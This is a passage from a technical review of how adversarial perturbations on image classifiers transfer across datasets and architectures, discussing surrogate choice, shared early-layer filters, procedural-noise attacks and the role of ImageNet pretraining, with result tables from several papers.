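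These networks very probably started from ImageNet weights, though Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they did. The bird dataset has about 6,000 training images, or 30 per species, and a large network trained from random weights would be very unlikely to reach 87% accuracy on so few. The use of ImageNet's normalisation also suggests ImageNet pretraining, as it did with CheXNet. If the networks were pretrained this way, the large loss on birds may be partly ordinary transfer between related networks.

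The coarse-grained classifiers come from a public code collection and use a different normalisation, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. They probably started from random weights, in which case inherited weights cannot explain the results on CIFAR, where the generator did far more damage than the gradient attack. These results are the best evidence in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* for transfer between unrelated networks, although CIFAR's animals and vehicles are not very different from ImageNet's images.

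Architecture is a further complication. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes the two CIFAR targets as VGG-like, which favours attacks that use a VGG surrogate. The results for the four surrogates fit that description (accuracies in per cent, with the nine fine-grained targets averaged):

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN | Fine-grained |
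|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 93.78 | 74.27 | 77.59 | 96.03 | 90.85 |
| VGG-16 | 57.38 | 22.47 | 69.45 | 90.44 | 51.07 |
| VGG-19 | 57.88 | 23.12 | 69.84 | 88.89 | 58.71 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.49 | 33.48 | 69.91 | 89.46 | 47.08 |
| DenseNet-169 | 72.02 | 38.99 | 69.80 | 86.12 | 29.23 |

The two VGG surrogates were the best against CIFAR and the worst against the fine-grained targets, which are all variants of ResNet. DenseNet-169, which has skip connections like ResNet, was the worst against CIFAR and by far the best against the fine-grained targets. It cut the accuracy of the aircraft ResNet-50 from 92.23% to 8.04%. Aircraft therefore appear much more vulnerable than CIFAR-100 when the surrogate is DenseNet-169, but about equally vulnerable when it is VGG-16.

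Zhang and colleagues also trained one generator against all four surrogates. Compared with training against VGG-16 alone, this lowered the accuracy of the SENet-154 classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft by a further 23 to 24 points, but that of either CIFAR classifier by less than 3 points and that of the STL-10 classifier by 0.5. The gains were largest against the targets that were probably fine-tuned from ImageNet networks. ImageNet pretraining could explain this, but so could the surrogates' wider range of architectures. Only a comparison of fine-tuned targets with otherwise identical ones trained from scratch can separate the two explanations.

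### Why STL-10 is hardly harmed

STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet and were shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels. The attack lowered the STL-10 classifier's accuracy from 77.59% to about 70% with every surrogate. If transfer depended mainly on how closely the target's images resembled the surrogate's, STL-10 would have been the most vulnerable of the seven datasets.

The labels do not explain why accuracy fell more on some datasets than on others. The VGG-16 generator cut accuracy by 38.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.5% on STL-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten labels.

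The STL-10 classifier was almost certainly not pretrained on ImageNet, which would account for the low figure. A network pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs should score well above 77.59% on ten broad categories from the same collection. But the CIFAR-10 classifier probably started from random weights as well, so the lack of pretraining cannot explain the difference between the two.

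A more promising explanation is that the STL-10 classifier relies on different features. It had only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10 provides, and may have learned mostly broad colours and shapes. The gradient attack also had little effect on it, which suggests that it is not very sensitive to small changes of any kind. Smoothing the older generator of Naseer and colleagues removed most of the damage to CIFAR-10 but hardly changed the effect on STL-10.

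The classifier's low accuracy on clean images may also contribute. It mislabels more than a fifth of them, and those it labels correctly may be the easy ones, whose labels take a larger perturbation to change. Scale may also matter, since a pattern learned on photographs 224 pixels wide covers a different share of an object once the photograph has shrunk to 96 pixels.

STL-10 and SVHN looked so safe partly because of the surrogate features used to train the generator. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, generators trained on the features of vision transformers that had learned from unlabelled images did more damage to both datasets than the Beyond ImageNet Attack did. The best version on SVHN used a transformer called DINO. The paper attributes its advantage to DINO's sensitivity to global shape, which matters for recognising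 digits.

### Birds as the source

In a reverse test, Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on 5,794 bird photographs, with the bird ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table compares its effect with that of the ImageNet generator trained with ResNet-152, the surrogate most similar in design to the bird model. Each figure is the share of clean accuracy lost, and the figures for cars and aircraft are averages across SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101.

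| Target | From ImageNet (ResNet-152) | From birds (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 54.5% | 37.1% |
| Cars | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.2% | 11.9% |
| STL-10 | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| SVHN | 6.8% | 4.5% |

The bird generator also reduced the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 74.17% to 44.15%. This relative drop of 40.5% is larger than the drop on any of the six datasets in the table.

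The bird generator kept about 70% of the ImageNet generator's effect on aircraft and 77% on cars, but only 39% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues take the weak CIFAR results as a reason to train generators on a large dataset such as ImageNet. But a shortage of training images should weaken the attack by a similar amount on every dataset, and the losses were much larger on CIFAR.

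Inherited weights would explain this pattern, because the bird, car and aircraft classifiers were probably all fine-tuned from ImageNet networks and so most resemble the ImageNet classifiers. Image size would also explain much of it, because a generator trained on large bird photographs may learn patterns that do not fit into tiny pictures. The bird generator had even less effect on CIFAR-100 than the gradient attack on VGG-16 did, so its effect is not evidence that the bird and CIFAR-100 classifiers share vulnerabilities beyond a general fragility.

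### Newer generators on the same datasets

Most newer generators have been tested on fewer domains. Nakka and Alahi tested theirs only on birds, cars and aircraft, and *AIM* (2025), which also trains on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate, used three datasets, including birds and cars. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers probably started from ImageNet weights, so better results on them may not extend to digits or to networks trained from scratch.

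In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared six generators on the same three datasets. They then retrained each one with an extra rule that keeps its early layers close to a slowly updated average of its past versions. The rule is meant to preserve the outlines of objects until late in the process, so that the perturbation falls on the objects. Adding it to the Beyond ImageNet Attack lowered average accuracy by 6.89 points on cars and 4.98 on aircraft, but only 0.02 on birds.

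Accuracy fell proportionally most on aircraft in all twelve of these tests, and least on cars in eleven. The tests are not independent, though, because they used the same targets and five of the six generators attack middle-layer features. In the earlier results of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly more on cars than on birds when ResNet-152 was the surrogate.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, returned to all seven datasets with a harder task. Their generator receives a picture of a chosen class and tries to make the target assign that class to a different image. It learned from ImageNet alone, by making the altered image's middle-layer responses resemble those of the chosen picture. The budget was 16, and success means that the target gives exactly the chosen label. The table shows success rates in per cent for three surrogates, with the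 fine-grained results averaged over three targets:

| Dataset | Random guessing | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| Aircraft | 1 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| SVHN | 10 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 15.7 |

The fine-grained targets were the most vulnerable relative to guessing, and STL-10 was the only dataset on which every surrogate stayed below guessing. As with the Beyond ImageNet Attack, the VGG surrogate did best on CIFAR and the DenseNet surrogate on the fine-grained datasets.

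SVHN was the least harmed dataset in the untargeted tests, but here the attack succeeded more often on it than on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. One likely reason is that the attacker supplies a picture of the desired digit, and a generator that copies the picture's spatial layout can add faint strokes in the right places. The picture provides information about the target domain that Zhang and colleagues' generator never had. The larger perturbation budget may also have helped. The result therefore does not show that SVHN is vulnerable to perturbations made without any knowledge of digits.

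## Filters and adversarial patterns compared across datasets

The early-layer explanation assumes that networks trained on different domains learn similar filters near the input, and that the perturbations that mislead those networks have similar local patterns. Researchers have checked both assumptions by comparing filters and perturbations across domains.

### How the Energy Attack extracts patterns

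Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Energy Attack*, looked for local patterns that perturbations from different networks have in common. They attacked a surrogate in the usual way, using its gradients, and cut the resulting perturbations into small squares called patches. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. If each row of a matrix P lists the values in one patch, PCA computes

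K = PᵀP

and finds the patterns uᵢ for which K uᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ. Each uᵢ, called a component, is itself a small patch, and its energy σᵢ measures how much of the perturbations it accounts for. A patch of 5 by 5 colour pixels contains 75 values, so it has 75 components.

Suppose a patch is two neighbouring pixels and the perturbation repeats the row 10, 10, 10, −10, −10, −10. The first component changes both pixels equally, and the second changes them in opposite directions. Of the six patches in each cycle, four have equal values and two have opposite values, so the first component has two-thirds of the energy.

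To attack a new image, the method picks a component with probability proportional to its energy, so it would pick the equal-change patch two times in three. It sets every value in the patch to plus or minus the budget, tiles the patch over part of the image, and queries the target. It keeps the change if the target's error rises, and shrinks the tiled region when progress stops. Because the attack uses feedback from the target, it is not pure transfer.

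Shi and colleagues extracted components from two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a normally trained ResNet-34 and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They used these to attack four ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, with a budget of about 13. The natural baseline is Square Attack, a similar search that adds squares of a single colour and needs no surrogate. All these attacks succeeded on at least 99.5% of images, so the useful comparison is how many queries they needed. The table gives the average, with the median in brackets:

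| ImageNet target | Square Attack | Patches from normally trained network | Patches from adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 24 (1) | 18 (1) | 13 (1) |
| ResNet-18 | 34 (6) | 26 (1) | 20 (1) |
| Inception-v3 | 207 (45) | 201 (4) | 91 (1) |
| Vision transformer | 125 (36) | 225 (61) | 125 (42) |

Patches from the normally trained CIFAR-10 network only slightly reduced the average number of queries on the three convolutional targets, and on the transformer they did much worse than plain squares. Patches from the adversarially trained network more than halved the average number of queries on Inception-v3 but gave no advantage on the transformer.

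The medians are better evidence of transfer than the averages. In the published algorithm, the first query covers nearly the whole image with one tiled component, before the target has given any feedback. A median of 1 query on Inception-v3 therefore means a pattern taken from a CIFAR-10 network fooled the target on at least half of the images at the first attempt. Square Attack starts with random coloured stripes, which fooled it on fewer than half. The surrogates were trained on CIFAR-10 and the targets on ImageNet, so inherited weights are unlikely to explain the transfer.

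A smaller experiment tested patches across CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Patches from LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on the digits, fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 after 98 queries on average, compared with 566 for Square Attack. Against LeNet, the ResNet-34's patches needed 129 queries, Square Attack needed 123, and LeNet's own patches needed 27.

### Where the patterns match

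Shi and colleagues also directly compared the components of networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet. They sorted each network's components by energy, kept the top third, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. If two networks have the same patterns in the same order, the high similarities lie along the diagonal of the resulting grid.

The clearest matches involved adversarially trained networks. Two of these networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, had almost the same components. For normally trained networks, the high similarity values were scattered across the grid. Similarity fell towards the level of random images when the patches were 15 by 15 or 28 by 28 pixels instead of 5 by 5. Untrained networks did not match each other much even on small patches.

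Some of the matching follows from the method. When patches come from every position in an image, each pixel of a patch has roughly the same statistics as its neighbours. For a two-pixel patch, this forces one component to change both pixels equally and the other to change them by equal amounts in opposite directions, whatever the perturbation looks like. For larger patches, it pushes the components towards waves of different frequencies and directions. Networks can then differ mainly in the energy of each wave, and so in the order of the components. A match along the diagonal may mean only that two networks' perturbations spread their energy similarly across frequencies, which would support the frequency explanation at least as much as the early-layer one.

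The loss of similarity in large patches is also ambiguous. A patch of 28 by 28 colour pixels has 2,352 components. Many of these probably have nearly equal energies, so their order could differ by chance, even between networks with similar perturbations.

### Whether data and labels matter

To find out where the similarity comes from, Shi and colleagues trained a LeNet and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions, on MNIST digits with randomly assigned labels. The two networks' components matched each other and resembled those of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Shi and colleagues conclude that the patterns are "independent of datasets and are intrinsic to vision architectures".

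Their own control casts doubt on this conclusion. Untrained copies of the same two architectures showed little similarity, so the patterns come from training on images, even with meaningless labels, and not from the architecture alone.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) shows mathematically that training on random labels aligns the principal components of a network's weights with those of its data. This alignment could produce similar patterns in networks trained on digits and networks trained on photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values in both. If this is the mechanism, the patterns depend on the data, and a domain with unusual image statistics could produce different ones.

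Labels can also affect first-layer filters. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) compared the filters of networks trained on true and on random labels. When the true label depended on how much of a certain local pattern each image contained, the two sets of filters no longer had correlated profiles. Random digit labels cannot reveal this effect because they are unrelated to local patterns, but diagnoses that depend on fine tissue texture might well show it.

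### General and specific layers

The standard evidence for common early detectors comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues' *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network does as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general, at least for that pair of tasks.

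Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. A control network, which received frozen layers from a network trained on B itself, also lost accuracy when the network was split at the middle layers, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and retraining only the upper ones could not restore the fit. This lost co-adaptation explains most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation explains most of it at layers 6 and 7.

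When the categories were split into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones, the drop in accuracy reached 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the random split. Random filters did much worse. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more.

However, both halves of ImageNet contain everyday photographs, so similar early filters were to be expected, as *Neural Dataset Generality* (2016) points out. The first layer can look quite different in another domain. *Anatomy-specific classification of medical images using deep convolutional nets* (2015) trained a network on CT scans, and its first-layer filters captured low frequencies, whereas published networks trained on photographs had filters for both low and high frequencies. The small retinal network of Raghu and colleagues was another apparent exception.

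Yosinski and colleagues call features "general" if a second task can use them when they are copied over. They did not measure whether a network trained on that task would have learned the same features. This also leaves a gap, because a perturbation can transfer through shared detectors only if the target network already has them.

### A collection of 1.4 billion filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the filters that networks learned in *CNN Filter DB*. They collected 647 public models trained on 71 datasets, which they sorted into 16 visual categories, such as natural scenes, CT scans and seismic images. They extracted 1,464,797,156 filters of size 3×3 from these models.

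They divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted, and described it as a mixture of nine basic patterns found by PCA. To compare two groups of filters, they measured how much the distribution of each pattern's share differed between them, giving more weight to the patterns that explained more of the variation. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical.

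The differences were small for most visual categories. The medical models were outliers, but many of their layers contained filters with weights close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the differences in their collection to such defective layers rather than to filters with distinct shapes. They conclude that a network can be pretrained on almost any dataset that is large and varied enough.

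The comparison by depth fits the early-layer explanation less well. Filters differed most between classification models in the first and last layers. If networks agreed most closely near the input, the first layers should have differed least.

The collection is limited evidence about domains. More than half of the models (355) are ImageNet classifiers, and some of the others may have started from ImageNet weights, which would make their filters similar whatever they were later trained on. The collection also includes only 3 by 3 filters, so it leaves out the first layer of the standard ResNet-50, which uses 7 by 7 filters. Finally, two networks can contain the same mix of filters but connect them differently, so a perturbation that excites one combination of filters may have little effect on another.

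### Deep filters that are also general

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues argue that general filters occur at every depth. They studied depthwise separable networks, which split a convolution into two steps. A depthwise step applies a separate small filter to each channel, and a pointwise step mixes the channels at each position. Only the depthwise filters respond to spatial patterns such as edges.

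One study trained ConvNeXt, a modern network with depthwise filters, on the same kind of split between man-made and natural categories that Yosinski and colleagues used. Accuracy on the natural categories was 86.9% with the network's own filters, and it was the same when every depthwise filter was copied from a network trained on the man-made categories and frozen. Shuffling the copied filters among the layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%.

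This test is easier than the 2014 test because the pointwise layers, which hold more of the weights, were still trained. In ResNet-50, which has ordinary convolutions, freezing all 49 copied layers preserved 92.5% of the original accuracy. Smaller ResNets lost much more accuracy, so deep layers are not general in every network.

Babaiee and colleagues also exchanged depthwise filters between datasets. Their baseline was a network given frozen filters learned on its own dataset. Compared with that baseline, filters learned on food photographs raised the accuracy of a cat and dog breed classifier from 52.4% to 61.9%. Filters learned on cats and dogs lowered the food classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 78.2%. The food dataset has about 75,000 training images and the pet dataset about 4,000. Across the pairs, filters from larger datasets generally worked better, regardless of how similar the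 pictures were. A target trained from scratch on a few thousand images may therefore have quite different filters from an ImageNet surrogate, even if it would have learned similar ones from more data.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, the same group (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the hypothesis to eight filters. They replaced each depthwise filter in trained networks with a·f + b, where f is the best-fitting of eight patterns and a and b are numbers. In the largest ConvNeXt, this reduced 49,632 distinct filters to eight patterns, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. With eight random patterns, it fell to 0.09%. The patterns found on one ConvNeXt also worked in HorNet, which has a different design; accuracy there fell from 82.3% to 76.0%.

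A smaller ConvNeXt with the eight patterns frozen from the start of training reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% when it learned its own filters. The patterns are mostly simple edge detectors, plus a blur and a spot detector. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) found that networks using idealised mathematical versions of them were almost as accurate on ImageNet as networks with learned filters.

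These results strengthen the case for common detectors but weaken the case for emphasizing early layers. If spatial filters are alike at every depth, an attack on a middle layer could exploit them as well as an attack on the first. The difference between networks would then be how they combine the filters. Babaiee and colleagues could not test this properly, because freezing the pointwise layers reduced accuracy even when those layers came from the same dataset. On the food dataset, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%.

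### Patterns made without a surrogate

If edge detectors are common to many networks, an attacker may be able to disturb them without inspecting any network. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried this with procedural noise, the kind of formula that graphics software uses to draw textures such as marble. Their Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small striped blob at random positions. Each blob has the form

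g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos(2π(x cos ω + y sin ω)/λ)

where λ is the width of one stripe cycle, ω sets the direction, and a larger σ makes the blob smaller. First-layer filters in photograph networks often have this shape. Perlin noise, the other type, varies smoothly between random values on a grid, and a sine function turns it into winding bands.

An edge detector with three identical rows of −1, 0 and 1 shows why such patterns can be so effective. Vertical stripes with repeating columns of 16, 16, −16 and −16 produce an output of 96 or −96 at every position, the largest possible when each pixel can change by at most 16. Columns that alternate between 16 and −16 produce an output of zero, so the stripes need a suitable width.

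Co and colleagues tested 1,000 patterns of each type on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16. They counted every wrong label, including those the classifier would have given anyway. Inception-v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the clean photographs and 27.0% with random noise that changed every value by the full budget. With the median Gabor pattern it mislabelled 49.1%, and with the median Perlin pattern 57.7%. The same Perlin pattern could also mislead several networks:

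| ImageNet target | Error on clean images | Error with one Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

This pattern was the most effective of the 1,000 on Inception-v3, so a typical one would do less damage.

This experiment used no surrogate, so the attack cannot have depended on weights shared by a surrogate and a target. The inherited-weights explanation is therefore incomplete, at least for photograph classifiers. The Energy Attack's first query is also a repeating pattern, so much of its success may come from repetition and a suitable frequency, and little from CIFAR-10. Repeating the attack with tiled simple waves that don't come from a network would show how much the surrogate adds.

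Co and colleagues argue that procedural noise exploits low-level features, partly because it resembles the filters in early layers and universal perturbations computed from those layers. The resemblance is some evidence for this, but Gabor noise was a weaker attack than Perlin noise even though it looks more like individual edge detectors. Co and colleagues suggest that Perlin noise may contain a more complex mixture of low-level features.

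Co and colleagues also tested YOLO v3, a network that locates objects in photographs. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy. But YOLO v3 was also tested on everyday photographs, and it normally starts from ImageNet weights. They did not test digits, X-rays or other distant domains, and they left the vulnerability of fine-tuned networks to future work.

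### Whether perturbations work through common filters

The early-layer explanation requires networks to have similar filters, but this similarity alone does not show that perturbations work through those filters. Shi and colleagues suggest that their patches are the patterns that most strongly activate a network's units, but they compared patches only with other patches and did not measure activations.

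Filter compatibility also does not predict how much damage an attack will do. In the exchange experiments of Babaiee and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier performed exactly as well with ImageNet filters as with its own, and an STL-10 classifier performed slightly better with them. But the VGG-16 generator of Zhang and colleagues did far more damage on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

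Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to a causal test. They reset some layers of trained networks and retrained only those layers on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers made the networks much harder to fool, while retraining only the late layers did not. Conversely, when they retrained the first two of six blocks of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images, its robustness disappeared, although its accuracy on clean images barely changed. On ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered as well.

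These experiments show that early layers can stop a perturbation or let it through. But every perturbation has to pass through these layers, so filtering it out there would protect a network even if the original weakness were in later layers. The attacks also used each network's own gradients, and the experiments did not apply perturbations from one domain to another.

A more direct test would keep the perturbation fixed and change only the target's filters. For example, researchers could train two X-ray networks from random weights, one with filters frozen to the eight general patterns and the other with different frozen filters. They would choose a pair with equal accuracy and sensitivity to random noise. If perturbations from an ImageNet surrogate work through common filters, they should fool the network with the eight patterns more often.

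## Fine-tuned models against models trained from scratch

Many of the target models in the earlier experiments started from ImageNet weights, or very probably did, so we cannot use those results to separate the effect of inherited weights from other causes of transfer. The direct test is to train one architecture twice on the same images, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones, then attack both networks with a perturbation made on the ImageNet network. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) ran this test with a universal perturbation in *Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*.

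### One pattern, two kinds of target

All the networks were ResNet-18s, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50. The target datasets were CIFAR-10 and collections of pet breeds, animals (NICO), flowers, car models and food. Zhang and colleagues resized every image to the same dimensions, so image size cannot explain differences between datasets here, though it might in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

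They computed one universal pattern on the ImageNet network, added it to the test images of each dataset, and measured the share of clean accuracy that each target network lost. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, is a loss of 75%. They describe the loss as obvious for the fine-tuned networks and trivial for those trained from scratch.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet network on an artificial dataset they had made of the 26 letters, with 1,000 training images per letter. They computed universal patterns that made the finished network read any image as a chosen letter, then tried these patterns on the same network at earlier points in its training. The patterns already worked very well in the first batches, before the network had seen many letters, so its sensitivity to them must have come mostly from the ImageNet weights.

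The patterns for the fine-tuned network looked like noise. Those for a network trained from scratch on letters contained visible strokes of the chosen letter and were much less effective.

### Fine-tuned networks are more fragile

A universal pattern could harm fine-tuned networks more simply because they are easier to upset. Zhang and colleagues measured this fragility by attacking each network with its own gradients, at a very small budget (0.5, presumably on the scale of 0 to 255). These attacks involve no transfer. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

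| Dataset | From scratch, clean | From scratch, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35.98 | 4.93 | 88.74 | 10.19 |
| Animals | 65.79 | 26.68 | 92.71 | 20.15 |
| Flowers | 52.61 | 40.27 | 89.17 | 18.38 |
| Cars | 26.56 | 3.33 | 60.63 | 0.31 |
| Food | 53.98 | 4.76 | 71.80 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.38 | 50.71 | 92.38 | 0.02 |
| Letters | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 2.90 |

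On CIFAR-10, the network trained from scratch kept more than half of its accuracy, while the fine-tuned one lost almost all of it. The fine-tuned network might therefore be more fragile in general, so that random noise would also harm it more, and the test with the universal pattern has no noise baseline to rule this out. But on pets, cars and food, both kinds of network lost at least 86% of their accuracy to their own attacks, so general fragility is a weaker explanation there.

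The fragility seems to come from what the network learned in pre-training, not from pre-training itself. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained one network on 200,000 ImageNet photographs and another on 200,000 images of letters, then fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images, at 81.43% and 80.17%. Under attack, accuracy fell to 2.12% for the network pre-trained on photographs and to 36.55% for the one pre-trained on letters.

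### Similar early layers were not enough

Zhang and colleagues also compared what the networks had learned, using a measure called SVCCA. It takes the responses of a layer in each network to the same images and keeps the main directions in which those responses vary. It then finds weighted combinations of one network's responses that correlate with combinations of the other's. The score runs from 0 to 100.

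On every dataset, the fine-tuned network was more similar to the ImageNet network than to the one trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned network and the one trained from scratch were relatively alike near the input and differed more at the end. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the layers near the input extract edges and simple textures that are useful for both tasks.

The perturbations hardly harmed the networks trained from scratch, even though these networks were relatively similar near the input. This is hard to explain by early layers alone, because that explanation predicts real damage to any network with similar detectors, whatever its starting weights.

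However, SVCCA may miss the kind of similarity that matters. If a unit in one network responds to four images with 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a unit in another responds with 10, 20, 30 and 40, their correlation is perfect, even though the second unit reacts ten times as strongly to the same change. SVCCA also discards directions in which the responses vary little on ordinary images, and a perturbation may act in those directions.

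The training settings may also have widened the gap. The learning rate for the feature layers was a hundredth of the rate for the final layer, so fine-tuning probably left the ImageNet weights nearly intact. If the networks trained from scratch used the same low rate, their early filters may have stayed close to random. That would help explain why they reached only 27% on cars and 36% on pets.

Finally, one fixed pattern is a weak test because it must work on every image without adapting to any of them, so a stronger attack might succeed where it fails. For example, the VGG-16 generator in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* greatly reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier that had probably started from random weights. The result of Zhang, Sang and colleagues is good evidence that ImageNet weights make a network much easier to mislead with an ImageNet pattern, but it does not show that transfer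 is impossible without those weights.

### Raising the first layer's responses

If fine-tuned networks inherit weaknesses, an attacker should target the weights that fine-tuning changes least. Ban and Dong designed a universal pattern to do this in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). They assume the attacker can download a public pre-trained network but knows nothing about the dataset that someone else will use to fine-tune it.

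They first measured how far the weights of each layer moved during fine-tuning, and found that later layers moved more. Their attack therefore uses the first layer. Let f₁(x + δ) be the list of that layer's responses to image x with the pattern δ added. The attack searches for the pattern, within the budget, that maximises the average over ImageNet images of

‖f₁(x + δ)‖²

which is the sum of the squared responses. If a layer's two responses are 3 and 4, the sum is 25, and a pattern that doubles both raises it to 100. The cosine loss in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* would ignore this doubling. Ban and Dong want to lift all the responses at once, so that the useful ones no longer stand out to the later layers. Their strongest version also optimises the pattern on images of pure random noise with varying brightness and contrast, which makes it less dependent on photographs.

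The table shows percentage error rates for ResNet-101 classifiers at a perturbation budget of about 13. All the classifiers started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The ordinary universal pattern comes from the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Dataset | Clean images | Ordinary universal pattern | First-layer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 9.4 | 36.6 | 95.0 |
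| Cars | 10.2 | 48.7 | 94.2 |
| Aircraft | 23.0 | 76.1 | 92.9 |
| Birds | 21.2 | 52.6 | 91.8 |
| STL-10 | 2.7 | 31.2 | 90.1 |
| Food | 12.1 | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| Textures | 29.0 | 63.4 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 52.4 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| SVHN | 2.6 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Average | 12.8 | 43.9 | 72.2 |

Adding the full perturbation budget to every pixel, which only brightens the picture, left the average error at 13.0%. This is a weaker control than random noise because edge detectors don't respond to a uniform change.

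In the STL-10 row, a classifier that began with ImageNet weights mislabelled 90% of the images. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, an STL-10 classifier that had almost certainly not been pre-trained on ImageNet lost only a tenth of its accuracy. The attacks and budgets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is what we would expect if inherited weights help perturbations transfer.

The SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers had the same starting weights as the others but were hardly affected, so shared starting weights do not guarantee transfer. When the network was a ResNet-50 pre-trained by the same method, however, the first-layer pattern fooled the classifiers on more than three-quarters of SVHN digits and 55% of CIFAR-10 images, but only 45% of STL-10 images. Which datasets look safe therefore depends partly on the network.

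An attack's success on ImageNet poorly predicted its success after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the ordinary pattern caused an error rate of 88.1%, while the basic first-layer pattern (made without noise images) caused only 37.4%. Across the ten fine-tuned classifiers, the ordinary pattern averaged 43.9% and the first-layer pattern 66.9%. Similarly, attacking a middle layer worked best on ImageNet, but attacking the lowest layer worked best after fine-tuning.

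Ban and Dong explain the reversal by comparing the directions in which different images push the pattern during the search. For the ordinary attack, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.002, so they were almost unrelated. This attack pushes each image towards its nearest label boundary, which varies from image to image and changes when the labels do. For the first-layer attack, the similarity was 0.61. Nearly all images pushed the pattern in a similar direction, so images from another dataset may well do the same.

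Longer fine-tuning made one classifier more vulnerable to the attack. After five epochs of fine-tuning on STL-10, its accuracy was 95.38% on clean images and 55.02% on images with the pattern. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen to 97.01%, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. A simple account of inheritance does not explain this result, because longer fine-tuning should move the weights further from their starting point and so weaken the attack.

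Ban and Dong attacked only pre-trained networks, so their results cannot show how much of the damage requires inherited weights. A pattern that strongly excites edge detectors might also mislead networks trained from scratch, much as Co and colleagues misled several ImageNet networks with procedural noise, without using a surrogate.

### The weakest layer depends on the pre-training

The first layer is not always the best place to attack. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared three vision transformers of the same design, pre-trained on ImageNet by different methods. AugReg learned to predict labels, MAE to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and DINO learned without labels by comparing altered versions of the same picture.

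A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which the model's layers update in turn. The attack alters the image to lower the average cosine similarity between its tokens and the corresponding tokens of the clean image. It starts with the first layer. If the similarity there stays above 0.25, it attacks layers 4 to 12 together, then starts again with only the four layers that were disturbed most.

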